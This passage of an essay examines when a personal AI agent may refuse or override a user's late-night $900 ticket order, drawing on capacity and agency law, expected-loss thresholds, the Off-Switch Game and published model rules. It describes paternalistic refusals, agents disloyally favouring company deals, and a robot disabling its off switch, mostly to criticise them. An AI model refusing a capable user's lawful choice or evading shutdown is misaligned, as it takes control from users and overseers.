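If a principal loses the capacity to do something herself, her agent loses his authority to do it for her. According to the American Law Institute, this happens only once he has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found that she lacks capacity. She can prevent it by signing a document in advance that preserves his authority, such as a durable power of attorney. He may then have to make decisions for someone who can no longer correct him.

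Whether someone else may decide for a person depends first on whether she can decide for herself. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can, and an unwise decision is not enough to prove otherwise. A person lacks capacity for a particular decision only if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate her choice. Mara would pass this test on Friday night if she knew the price and could explain why she wanted to go. The agent's 70% estimate is at most evidence that her decision is unwise.

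She might fail the test if she were too drunk to understand what the weekend costs. But anyone deciding for her would have to consider whether she was likely to regain capacity, as she probably would by morning, and whether the decision could wait.

Suppose instead that Mara buys the tickets and then suffers a serious head injury. She can't manage money, but she keeps saying she wants to go to the concert, and her doctors think she could go with help. Her brother holds her power of attorney and has until Monday to resell the tickets.

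Under substituted judgment, a standard that many American states use for medical decisions, he would ask what Mara would choose if she had capacity. Her savings goal, her ticket purchases and her past regrets would all be evidence. This is the legal standard closest to acting on a predicted verdict, and both are weak when the prediction is wrong, as relatives' predictions often are. The standard also helps little with someone who has never had capacity, because there are no earlier choices to extrapolate from.

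Under the Mental Capacity Act, Mara's brother would have to act in her best interests. He must consider her past and present wishes and feelings, anything relevant that she wrote while she had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence her. He should also consult the people who care for her. But he must also weigh how much she would enjoy the evening and whether she now needs the money for her care, so he could decide differently even if everyone agreed on what she would have chosen before she lost capacity.

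The UN committee that monitors the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects the best-interests standard for adults. In General Comment No. 1 (2014), the committee holds that people keep the right to make legally recognized decisions whatever their mental abilities, and that states should help them decide rather than appoint others to decide for them. If serious efforts to find out what someone wants fail, the committee says others should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences". Mara is still saying what she wants, so on this view her brother should keep the tickets and arrange the help she needs.

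This view is disputed. The committee's comments don't bind states, and Australia and Canada had both declared on ratifying the convention that they understood it to allow substitute decision-making in some circumstances. Critics also worry about people whose present wishes would do them great harm, such as a man who starts giving away his life savings during a manic episode. If nobody is allowed to stop him, he may be destitute by the time he recovers.

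One proposed solution separates the man's will, meaning his settled values, from his preferences, meaning what he asks for now. His relatives could then protect his savings in the name of his will. This seems right during his manic episode, but somebody has to decide which of his wishes are settled, and that person gains much of the power the committee wanted to take away. Applying the distinction to people with full capacity would be worse. Mara's agent could call January's goal her will and Friday's order a mere preference, then refuse her while claiming to respect both.

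Capacity law also provides for outside review. In England and Wales, the Court of Protection can rule on whether someone has capacity and what is in her best interests, and it can remove an attorney who abuses his position. Outside review matters because someone who lacks capacity may be unable to notice that her representative is getting her wishes wrong.

### Trustees and investment managers

A trustee, one of DeMott's substitutes, holds property for the beneficiaries on terms that the trust's creator set, which may give him wide discretion. If Mara's aunt left $20,000 in trust for her education and let the trustee decide what to pay and when, he could refuse to pay for a concert even if Mara clearly asked him to. A court would generally intervene if he acted dishonestly, exceeded his powers or ignored the purpose of the trust, but not merely because the judge would have been more generous.

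The trustee's power to refuse comes from Mara's aunt, who owned the money and chose to attach conditions to it. It doesn't depend on a prediction that Mara would agree with him on reflection, so it isn't a precedent for overriding her on that basis. If Mara had put her own savings in trust with herself as the only beneficiary, English law would normally let her end the trust and take the money back.

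An investment manager is closer to a personal agent, because his client still owns the money. The two agree on her aims and how much risk she will accept, and he then buys and sells without asking her about each trade. He has to infer much of what she would want. But if she tells him to sell everything and send her the cash, he normally has to do it, though he can first warn her that it is a bad time to sell.

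In all these roles, representatives use presumed wishes to fill gaps in their instructions or to decide for someone who can't speak for herself. Presumed wishes rarely override a capable person's current instruction about her own property. The law could be wrong about this, or right only about human representatives. One reason for the rule is that representatives are tempted to conclude that their principals want whatever suits the representatives, and courts find such claims hard to disprove. A well-tested predictor might weaken that reason, but it would not remove the boundary Cholbi draws between a person's own decisions and other people's.

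### Who would owe loyalty to the user

*Agents Aren't Agents* (2026) argues that an AI system cannot be an agent in the legal sense, because it can't make agreements, hold property or lose a licence. The user's legal agent, if she has one, is the company that provides the system. She has none when, for example, she books a flight through an airline's own AI assistant, because the assistant acts for the airline and she is the third party on the other side of the deal.

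An assistant that appears to work for its user may serve someone else. Riedl and Desai call this the agentic loyalty problem. In their example, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and $450, but buys it at the higher price because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. The user paid less than her limit, so she may be happy with the purchase and never learn of the lower price.

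In another example from Desai and Riedl, an agent buys a phonograph for $350 although another shop sells the same model for $300. It chooses the more expensive shop because that shop has committed to ending animal cruelty, which fits the values the agent was trained on. The company earns nothing from this, but Desai and Riedl still consider it disloyal. An agent that turned down Mara's concert because it was trained to favour thrift would be disloyal in the same way, even if nobody profited.

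Desai and Riedl propose training agents to be loyal and to disclose whether they are acting for a user, in addition to the usual aims of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They use agency law as a list of harms to prevent and don't want courts to apply it directly to software. They worry that treating a program as a separate actor would help companies escape responsibility for it. For example, after Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about a fare, the airline claimed that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

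Several companies may influence one agent, including those that train the model, host it and build the product. Desai and Riedl point out that OpenAI's published rules of February 2025 ranked the platform's instructions above the developer's, and the developer's above the user's. In an approved example, a shop's assistant declined to help a customer buy a competitor's product. They conclude that an AI agent acting this way would legally be the shop's agent, not the customer's. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with the "shadow principals" of AI agents, but would adapt the law rather than abandon it.

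*Agents Aren't Agents* argues that an AI agent can't have undivided loyalty to its user while so many parties set the rules. It also warns that an agent loyal only to its user would become a "henchman" that carries out illegal or harmful orders. It concludes that the only plausible legal agent is the provider, which would take full responsibility for what its AI agents do. This seems the best starting point, because the provider chooses which sellers to make deals with and what the agent does by default, and because damages and lost licences can't deter a program. The provider could seek compensation from the model's developer if the fault lay in the training.

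Providers may try to escape such duties through their terms of service, but agency law offers one protection. Under section 8.06, a principal's consent excuses disloyal conduct only if her agent deals fairly with her and discloses the material facts, and if the consent covers a specific act or a specified type of act that she could reasonably expect. A vague clause about "commercial partners" would probably fail that test. But *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that the parties can modify agency duties by contract and that the rules vary by state, so Mara could not count on this protection everywhere.

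### Whether a duty of best interests invites override

In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) proposes a broader duty for conversational agents. The companies that design and deploy them would have to act in their users' best interests, avoid or disclose conflicts of interest, and protect private information, much as doctors and lawyers do. Erickson argues that companies take on these responsibilities when they design a system to seem like an attentive personal adviser. Under this duty, a system would not fulfil every request and might gently challenge a user's impulses.

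A company that has to serve Mara's best interests could use this duty to override her, refusing to buy the weekend tickets and describing the refusal as its legal obligation. Erickson acknowledges this risk but argues that a fiduciary should be an adviser, not a moral authority. The system could refuse to help with egregious acts, but it would still provide information about vaping or gambling, with a warning where appropriate. Erickson suggests considering how severe and likely a harm is, whether it is acute or chronic, and whether it affects other people. By these criteria, Mara's agent should give its advice and then buy the tickets, since the loss is modest and falls on her.

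The reply works for Mara's concert, but it leaves the company to judge which harms are serious enough, and the comparisons with professionals support that judgment less than they seem to. In Erickson's examples, a client asks a lawyer how to commit a crime and a patient asks a doctor how to harm himself. The lawyer would be refusing to help with a crime and the doctor would be withholding his own expertise, but neither would be stopping a capable adult from spending her own money on something legal. Liability could also make a company too cautious if it expected more lawsuits over purchases that users regret than over purchases it refused to make.

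A narrower duty would avoid most of this problem. Erickson quotes a definition of loyalty that rules out self-dealing and other "self-advantaging conduct without the beneficiary's consent". A provider could owe Mara loyalty in this sense, along with an agent's ordinary duties to keep her informed and follow her lawful instructions. It then couldn't choose more expensive seats to earn a commission, or refuse her because it also sells savings accounts.

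The narrower duty would protect users less when they are in real danger and not thinking clearly. Capacity law covers some of those cases, but it requires evidence of an impairment and lets a court review the decision. A provider that wants the power to override its users in an emergency should have to meet comparable conditions, and Mara's 70% chance of regret would not meet them.

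## Choosing between obeying, asking, delaying and overriding

Even if Mara had given her agent permission to refuse her, it would still have to decide whether a 70% chance of rejection is high enough to use that permission. One way is to compare how much harm each option would do her on average, allowing for the chance that the prediction is wrong.

### The threshold for an override

Let p be the chance that Mara would reject the purchase on reflection. If the agent makes the purchase and she would have rejected it, she loses L1. If it blocks a purchase she would have endorsed, she loses L2. She also loses A whenever the agent overrides her, even if it correctly predicted that she would reject the purchase, because it has stopped her from spending her own money.

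Obeying costs her p × L1 on average, and overriding costs her (1 − p) × L2 + A. Overriding is therefore better only if

p > (L2 + A) / (L1 + L2).

Suppose the weekend would be worth $500 to Mara if she regrets it and $1,400 if she doesn't. At a price of $900, L1 is $400 and L2 is $500. If she would pay $200 to avoid a refusal, A is $200 and the threshold for refusing is 700/900, or 0.78. If the agent ignores A, the threshold falls to 500/900, or 0.56. Her 70% chance of regret lies between these thresholds, so the right choice depends on A. Obeying and refusing break even when A is $130. Once A reaches $400, the threshold is 1, and no prediction of regret, however confident, could justify a refusal.

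The agent can also ask her now, or wait until 9 am and ask her then. Suppose she would pay $20 to avoid a question, and that a question prevents half of the mistaken purchases. Suppose also that waiting carries a 40% chance of the tickets selling out overnight, and that she would pay $60 to avoid the delay.

| Option | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | 0.7 × 400 | 280 |
| Override | 0.3 × 500 + 200 | 350 |
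| Ask now | 20 + half of 280 | 160 |
| Wait until 9 am | 0.3 × 0.4 × 500 + 60 | 120 |

Asking beats obeying even if the question prevents only one mistaken purchase in 13. The assumption that it prevents half is a guess, though it is close to the 47% of conflicts in which Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects changed a choice to fit a rule they had endorsed. The choice between asking and overriding also depends on A, because if A were zero, overriding would cost 150, slightly less than asking.

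Questions lose their value if the agent asks too many. If Mara gets ten a week, she will start tapping "yes" without reading, and each question will cost her $20 and prevent nothing. With the figures above, a question is worth asking only when obeying would cost more than $40 on average. A T-shirt ordered late at night might cost her $15 in regret, well below that threshold, so the agent should buy it without asking.

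Waiting looks best in the table, but that could easily change. Asking is better if the chance of a sell-out is above two-thirds. Waiting is also no longer best if Mara resents an unrequested delay as much as a refusal, which she might, since she told the agent to buy and it didn't. The agent can avoid most of that resentment by asking whether she would like it to wait, which is unnecessary if she already agreed to such waits in January.

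### Who sets the cost of an override

Only Mara knows how much she would mind a refusal, and her purchase history contains almost no evidence of it. The agent could ask her in January how she would feel if it blocked a purchase that she later agreed was a bad idea. Her answer may vary by subject. She might be grateful for a refusal to buy shoes but furious about one that separates her from her friends.

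The company that provides the agent could set A instead, but a company that sells savings accounts would gain by setting it low, and one that sells tickets would gain by setting it high. Either way, the agent would seem to be following the arithmetic, and Mara could not tell that the company had chosen A to get the result it wanted.

Until she gives a figure for A, the safest default is to treat it as at least as large as L1, which rules out overrides for her own good. If she wants a stricter agent, she can tell it so in one sentence. A user whose agent already refuses her may find the setting harder to change, especially if she doesn't know it exists.

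Some people would object to assigning a number to a refusal, because they think refusing Mara wrongs her and shouldn't be weighed against a bad weekend. On Cholbi's view, a large enough benefit can outweigh the disrespect in paternalism, so a high A roughly represents his position. Anyone who thinks no benefit could outweigh that disrespect should leave overriding out of the table.

### Acting only on high estimates

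An agent that overrides only when its estimated chance of regret is above a threshold will tend to act on estimates that are too high, even if its estimates are right on average. Suppose Mara places 100 orders, each with a 60% chance that she will regret it. The agent's noisy estimates put half the orders at 40% and half at 80%, which averages to the correct 60%. But with a threshold of 78%, the agent overrides exactly the 50 orders whose chance of regret it has overestimated.

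Mara loses an average of 400 from each of these refusals, compared with the 240 she would have lost if the agent had obeyed. Using its estimate of 80%, the agent expects her to lose 300 if it overrides her and 320 if it obeys. It therefore expects each refusal to leave her 20 better off, but on average each one leaves her 160 worse off.

Better data about Mara would help, because noisier estimates tend to be further from the truth. The agent can also pull extreme estimates towards a base rate, as it did when other people's records lowered its estimate from 70% to 64%. Testing calibration is more direct, and the agent would need to do this separately for the estimates it acts on. That is hard, because when the agent blocks a weekend, Mara never finds out whether she would have regretted it.

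### The value of deferring

Asking Mara is valuable because her answer gives the agent information it lacks. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this value with a simple game. A robot is considering an action but is unsure how much good it would do a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot cares only about what is good for the person, who knows whether the action is good.

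If the human always chooses correctly, the robot never does worse by waiting for her decision, because she allows the action when it helps her and stops it when it doesn't. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would help her, even if it is 99% sure that the action is good.

In Mara's case, the action is blocking the purchase, and we can leave A out for now. Blocking gains her 400 if she would reject the weekend on reflection and loses her 500 if she wouldn't. With a 70% chance that she would reject it, blocking outright is worth 130 more than buying, on average. If the agent instead proposes blocking the purchase, and she always decides as she would on reflection, the average gain is 0.7 × 400, or 280. Deferring to her is therefore worth 150 more than blocking outright, because it avoids the 30% of cases in which blocking would be a mistake.

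This value shrinks as she makes more errors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake and who allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). She almost never errs when β is near zero, and she chooses at random when β is very large. If Mara's β is 200, deferring yields 235 on average, still above 130. If it is 1,000, deferring yields 111, and an agent that cared only about the expected gain would block the purchase without consulting her.

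When the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution, the advantage of waiting is

σ² × s − |μ| × c.

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the robot's belief about U. The slope s measures how quickly the person's chance of allowing an action rises as the action gets better for her, and c is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if it were overruled equally often but at random. Waiting is worthwhile only if the first term, which combines the robot's uncertainty with her good judgment, is larger than that loss.

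Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car should not offer the child an off switch, because it knows what it should do and the child doesn't. But the same reasoning applies to any adult an agent considers unreliable. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot has less reason to let a person switch it off if it is too certain of what she wants and knows she is irrational, while a robot that is too uncertain will keep waiting and be of little use.

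Mara's agent could drift towards the first of these problems. She regretted 12 of 20 late-night purchases, so it has reason to think she errs at midnight, and each year of data will make it surer of what she wants. The game also assumes that the robot can learn about a person's wishes only by letting that person decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn more and then choose for itself. Mara's agent can learn about her wishes from her messages, all of which it reads.

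The game also has no term like A. Deferring is valuable there only because it gives the robot information, so once the robot knows enough, it has no reason to let a person decide for herself. Setting A to 200 lowers the value of blocking outright from 130 to −70, which gives the agent a reason to defer to Mara however much it knows.

### When the agent's model of the person is wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers a person's values from her orders and then does what seems best by those values. If the second robot's model of her is correct, it never does worse on average than the obedient one, and it does better if she sometimes errs. It can only do better by sometimes disobeying her. The more she errs, the more it can eventually gain, but the longer it takes to learn, because her orders are poorer evidence of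 her values.

These results depend on the robot having a correct model of the person's values. In the simulations, each possible action had a set of features, and the person's values were weights on those features. When the robot's model left out some features, it disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than a robot that always followed orders. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still ended up doing as well as possible.

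An agent's model of Mara might include price, time of day and conflicts with her goals, but not whether a band is on its last tour. Friday's order would then look like a bad mistake, since nothing in the model could make the weekend worth $900. With a richer model, the agent could explain more strange orders. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest erring toward a model that is too complex rather than too simple.

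They also tested a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing a feature. The robot obeys the first ten orders, even when it predicts that another action would be better. For each order, it looks for values that would make the order the best choice, and checks whether it would have followed the order given those values. If it often can't find such values, its model probably lacks a feature, so it keeps obeying. Robots that ran this check did better than robots that didn't when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

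Mara's agent could do something similar by carrying out her orders for a few months and noting which ones it can't explain. The simulated people erred at random, though, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't. If Mara's midnight orders are systematically wrong, the agent might explain them all by concluding that she loves spending. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers make them "err on the side of obedience" until then.

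### Whether a calibrated agent would leave its user unhappy

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is more optimistic about agents that act on what people would prefer on reflection. One worry is that the user's idealized self would be happy with how far such an agent defers, while the actual user would not. Christiano thinks this is unlikely if the agent is well calibrated and understands people well enough, because it should then be right on average when it decides not to defer. Others have objected that a person who has reflected will disagree with her present self about many things, since that is the point of reflecting, so an agent that acts on her reflective wishes will often upset her as she is now.

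Suppose the agent overrides Mara on 100 purchases, each time predicting an 80% chance that she would reject the purchase on reflection. If those predictions are perfectly calibrated, she would reject 80 of the purchases. Suppose also, as before, that she approves of the refusal in two-thirds of the cases where she rejects the purchase, and never otherwise. She would then approve of about 53 refusals and resent the other 47, even though the agent is perfectly calibrated about the purchases.

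The agent would do much better if it predicted whether she would approve of the override itself. If it overrode her only when it was at least 90% sure that she would, and it was calibrated about that, she would on reflection resent at most about one override in ten. This prediction would also account for A, because her dislike of refusals affects whether she approves of them. To make it, the agent would need evidence of how she has felt about past refusals, which a new agent does not have.

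Even then, the claim holds only for Mara after reflection. At 11.41 pm, she has just told the agent to buy and it hasn't, so she is likely to be unhappy in almost every case. She could object even if overrides were rare among the thousands of things the agent does for her, just as an employer could object to an assistant who refused him once a month. Christiano himself allows that designers may want to make agents always defer, even where people would not prefer this on reflection, to protect against mistakes in the agent's reasoning.

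### Anthropic's and OpenAI's written rules

Two of the companies whose models power personal agents have published how they want those models to treat a user's choices. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Anthropic wants Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the way the user asked.

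Under the constitution, Claude should also give weight to a user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. It should avoid assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Mara's order is not ambiguous, so the constitution seems to imply that Claude should mention her savings goal and then buy the tickets. But Anthropic generally prefers judgment to strict rules, so it is hard to predict how much Claude would say first.

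Askell and colleagues describe acceptable reliance on Claude as the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation changes if she has said she wants to improve her own skills. If Mara had said in January that she wanted to get better at managing money, Claude might show her the figures instead of quietly rearranging her budget. What she would endorse on reflection limits how much the model does for her and how much it encourages her to depend on it, but doesn't give it general permission to refuse her orders.

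OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) relies more on the order of authority that Desai and Riedl pointed out, which ranks OpenAI above developers and developers above users. When two instructions at the same level contradict each other, the later one replaces the earlier one. Friday's order therefore prevails over January's goal where the two conflict, but if it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject, the model should assume that earlier context still matters.

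The Model Spec also lets a model set aside an instruction that it suspects is mistaken. This exception seems meant for slips, such as typing the 15th instead of the 14th. If an agent counted every order its user might regret as mistaken, it could turn this exception into a general power to override the user. That reading would conflict with OpenAI's stated aims of maximizing users' autonomy and avoiding paternalism.

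OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues against training models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's idea of what is good for society, because this would put OpenAI in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The argument applies equally to the company's idea of what is good for Mara. It has less force against an agent that uses her own standards, but the company would still have decided how the agent works out what those standards are.

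The same post lists considerations about side effects for agents that act in the world. Models should minimize irreversible actions, keep what they do in proportion to the objective, avoid bad surprises and favour reversible approaches, while still finishing the task quickly and effectively. These considerations are useful in Mara's case because they don't require a view about what she should want. If refundable tickets cost $45 more, the agent could offer them. Even if she forgot to cancel a quarter of the weekends she came to regret, the expected loss would be $115 (45 + 0.7 × 0.25 × 400), less than for any option in the table.

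OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists changes made on 18 August 2026, which mainly concern teenagers, false premises and how models describe their own limits. None of the listed changes alters how a model should treat an order that its user may regret.

The order of authority does not fully protect users of personal agents from developers' rules. The developer of a budgeting app built on OpenAI's models could tell its agent to block purchases after 11 pm, and the agent would generally have to comply. OpenAI gives developers this latitude because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose them to competitors. Competition protects Mara only if she can tell that the rule came from the developer and can switch to another agent without losing two years of records.

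### What assistants did in tests

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on six types of behaviour that they consider supportive of human agency, meaning a person's capacity to deliberately shape her own future. For each type, one model wrote 500 requests from imaginary users, and another scored the answers out of ten, deducting points for faults. Three of the types concern the choice between obeying and asking.

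| Behaviour | What the imaginary user did | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | Left out something important | 12.8% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | Asked the model to make a major life decision | 38.7% |
| Accepting the user's values | Put an unusual value ahead of a conventional benefit | 41.6% |

The scores are percentages of the available points, so 12.8% doesn't mean that the models asked a question 12.8% of the time. Still, most of them rarely asked. Twelve of the 20 scored under 10%, while one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9%. Its score dropped after almost any addition to the request, such as a word limit.

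On important decisions, a typical model expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action. Anthropic's models scored an average of 60.7% and OpenAI's 21.2%. Anthropic's did worst at accepting unusual values, scoring 23.3% against 56.2% for Meta's. In those tests, a user might care more about palindromic numbers than about money, and a model lost points for steering her back towards money. An agent with that tendency might also push Mara towards saving because it is the conventional choice.

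The second row shows how hard it is to define support for someone's agency. The imaginary users asked the model to decide for them and gave reasons, such as stress. A model scored well by declining to decide, and so disregarding a clear instruction for the user's own sake. Sturgeon and colleagues defend this scoring on the grounds that the decisions were important and the model knew little about the user. But it looks a lot like paternalism, and a user who had thought about the decision and wanted a recommendation could fairly complain.

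The scoring is only moderately reliable. When 468 people rated 900 of the answers, the scoring model's agreement with their average was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement. Individual raters agreed less with the rest of their group (0.32). All of the tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and the tests used single chat messages that were either incomplete requests or requests for a decision. Mara's order was complete and she had already decided, so the scores are weak evidence about whether a current agent would check with her before paying.

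### The case for intelligent disobedience

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that designers have made cooperative AI systems too obedient. Mirsky's model is the guide dog, which learns to refuse an order to cross the road when a car is coming. Artificial agents, in Mirsky's view, should have a similar ability, suited to their level of autonomy.

A framework that Mirsky developed with Peter Stone divides the process into five steps. The agent first needs standing objectives, such as keeping the person safe. It then works out what the person wants right now and how they plan to get it, and checks whether that plan conflicts with its objectives. If it does, the agent mediates, which can mean suggesting another plan, asking for clarification or, if necessary, overriding the order to prevent harm.

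Mara's standing objective would be the $12,000, her immediate objective would be the weekend, and her plan would be to pay $900 tonight. The agent would detect the conflict and could suggest the Saturday-only ticket and cheap room for $380. This is a good use of the framework, and the agent would not be disobeying Mara if it then did what she chose.

The guide dog is a weaker precedent for refusing Mara. The handler can't see the car, there is no time to explain, and a mistake could kill him. He also knows the dog will refuse dangerous orders and relies on it to. In the threshold, L1 is very large and L2 and A are very small, so even a modest chance of danger justifies a refusal. Mara, by contrast, can see the price and has time to hear an objection, and the worst outcome is that she is short of money in December.

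The comparison fits better if Mara is about to pay on a fake page that imitates the ticket seller's. She would lose all $900, so L1 is 900. If the agent stops the payment by mistake, she can buy the tickets elsewhere a few minutes later, so L2 might be 50. She would hardly resent the interruption, so A might be 50 too. The threshold is then 100/950, or about 11%. An agent that estimated a 20% chance of fraud should hold the payment and tell her why.

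## Weakness of will and advance instructions

Mara would thank her agent for holding a payment to a fake ticket seller, because she never wanted to send money to a thief. But she does want to go to the concert. The agent might still resist her order to buy a ticket because it looks like weakness of will, and because she asked in January for help with saving.

Mara's record shows a savings goal followed by an order for tickets, and at least four things could explain it. It may be akrasia, meaning that she is acting against her own judgment at the time she orders. She may have changed her mind about saving, perhaps because she no longer wants a flat. She may have learned something, such as that this is the band's last tour. Or her preference may shift with time, so that she favours saving when the spending is weeks away and spending when she can have the tickets tonight.

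The agent could narrow this down by asking her, as she orders, whether she thinks she should make this purchase and whether she would want to make a similar one next month from the same savings.

| What happened | Should she buy this one? | Should she buy a similar one next month? |
|---|---|---|
| Akrasia | No | No |
| Change of mind | Yes | Yes |
| News of the last tour | Yes | No |
| Preference that shifts with time | Yes | No |

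If she has heard news, the agent should buy the tickets. If she has changed her mind, it should buy them and ask whether to drop the goal. If she is acting from weakness of will, she already thinks she shouldn't buy them, so an offer to wait until morning would follow her present judgment rather than a prediction. But people also say "I really shouldn't" while happily ordering dessert, so the agent should offer to wait rather than assume she wants it to. The hardest case is a judgment that shifts with time, because she sincerely believes the weekend is worth the money when she places the order.

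### Present bias

Economists often explain such shifts by present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate. The usual model is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, for which John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, cites David Laibson, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. If a choice gives someone u₀ now, u₁ in the next period, u₂ in the one after that, and so on, its value to her now is

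u₀ + β × (δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …).

Delta (δ) is the ordinary exponential discount factor. Beta (β) reduces the value of every delayed outcome by the same fraction, however long the delay. A person with a β of 1 has no present bias.

Suppose that booking the weekend gives Mara 100 units of pleasure at once, from the excitement and her friends' replies, and 150 units of displeasure later, when she misses the money. Her β is 0.6 and her δ is 1. Tonight she values the purchase at 100 − 0.6 × 150 = 10, so she buys. A week earlier, the pleasure and displeasure were both still in the future, so she would have valued the purchase at 0.6 × (100 − 150) = −30 and decided against it, even though her information and her β were the same.

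As with steep hyperbolic discounting, holding the order and asking Mara again at 9 am would not help, because the pleasure of booking would again be immediate and the purchase would still be worth 10 to her. If the agent instead always waited until the next morning to carry out such orders, both the pleasure and the cost would lie in the future tonight. The order would then be worth −30 to her, and she wouldn't give it. The wait would have to apply at every hour, because otherwise she could order at 9 am and have the agent book immediately.

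Present bias may not explain Friday's order. If most of the pleasure comes from the concert, weeks away, β reduces the pleasure as much as the cost, so she would judge the purchase the same way on both dates. She may instead have ordered because she was tired, in which case asking her again in the morning might help.

The bias also makes later regret less reliable as evidence of a mistake. Once Mara has booked, the pleasure of booking is over and only the cost remains, so she might want her money back even if the pleasure had been worth 200. An agent that treats every return as proof of a bad decision would sometimes be wrong.

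*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) put a question similar to the one about next month to 1,777 current and former clients of a Philippine bank. They chose between a smaller sum now and a larger one in a month, then between a smaller sum in six months and a larger one in seven. About 27% were impatient in the first choice but more patient in the second, as present bias predicts. Ashraf and colleagues acknowledge that people may also answer this way because they are unsure about the future or answer carelessly.

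### Which judgment should count

John writes that people who know they have this problem can raise their "long-run welfare" by restricting their later choices. This favors what Mara wants a week ahead, and for good reason. At that distance she weighs the pleasure and the cost on the same scale, as she would from any earlier date. She gives the pleasure more weight only on the night itself.

However, judgments made in advance also have faults. In August, Mara may not remember how much a night with these friends means to her, and she can't know about a tour the band has not announced. Someone who always follows the judgment she made a week ahead may also cancel every treat, since each looks like a waste of money from that distance.

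Mara in December is also about as far from Friday's order as Mara in August, and she may be glad she went. If distance in time alone gave a judgment authority, Mara at 80 would outrank them both, and she may not care about the $12,000 at all. A better reason to follow an earlier judgment would be that Mara had thought about this kind of situation, known what she might have to give up, and asked her agent to hold her to it. Her request in January doesn't provide that reason, because she asked only for help with saving.

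### Instructions about later instructions

In an advance instruction, the principal tells the agent how to treat their later instructions. Suppose Mara had written in January: "If I order something unplanned that costs more than $200, wait until 9 am the next day before buying it, and let me cancel until then. Don't do this for medical costs, repairs or family emergencies. This rule ends on 31 December. You can drop it sooner if I ask, but only from 9 am the next day."

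If the agent then holds Friday's order, it is following Mara's earlier instruction and doesn't need to predict her regret. This answers much of Cholbi's objection to paternalism, because Mara's own judgment supports the wait. The conflict remains, though, since she is also telling the agent to buy now. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a later instruction generally replaces an earlier one. If that always applied, Friday's order would cancel her rule exactly when she wanted it to apply. A provider that wants to support such rules has to make an exception for them.

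The trigger in Mara's instruction is a price and the absence of a plan, both of which she can check for herself. If she had told the agent to wait whenever it thought she would regret something, the decision would again depend on its 70% estimate, and she couldn't know beforehand when it would stop her. The instruction's scope excludes spending she wouldn't want to delay, such as a train ticket to her grandmother's funeral.

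The delay has to outlast Mara's impulse without costing her too much. In the earlier calculation, waiting until 9 am cost her $120 on average, half for the annoyance of a delay she hadn't requested and half for the risk that the tickets would sell out. If she has agreed to the wait and doesn't mind it, the cost falls to $60. This assumes she decides well by morning, but present bias might prevent that if she could order again and get the tickets immediately.

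The expiry date matches the end of the savings goal. Without it, the agent might still be holding her orders three years later because of a plan she has forgotten.

Revocation is the hardest part of the rule to design. If Mara could cancel the rule with one word at 11.41 pm, it would be only a reminder. If she could never cancel it, her decision in January would control her money in October, and under ordinary agency law she couldn't bind herself in that way. She should therefore always be able to revoke the rule, but revoking it should take longer than the impulse lasts. When the rule delays her order, the agent should tell her so and explain how to revoke the rule.

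### Alice and the fast food

A case in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows what happens when an instruction lacks these parts. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier by refusing any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to disregard her earlier requests and help her order fast food. Carroll and colleagues use the case to introduce a formal model of changing preferences. They say it may be unclear whether the assistant should respect her original preference or her present autonomy.

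Alice's first instruction covers any future request, has no expiry date, and doesn't say how she can withdraw it. Now that she has asked for a burger and told the assistant to set the instruction aside, it can remind her why she gave the instruction and offer to wait, but if she still wants the food, it should order it. One could argue that it should refuse, since she plainly expected to ask for such food and wanted it to say no. But she has also withdrawn the instruction, and she never said that she would need to wait or give a reason before doing so. If she had written that any withdrawal takes effect after an hour, the assistant should make her wait the hour.

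An assistant that always served the original Alice would cause a different problem. Carroll and colleagues warn of "reward lock-in", in which a system keeps pursuing what a person wanted at the start. They imagine a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a user, Charlie, while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It may go on encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. An expiry date on the original preferences would have forced both Alice's assistant and Charlie's chatbot to check whether they still held.

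### Experiments with commitment

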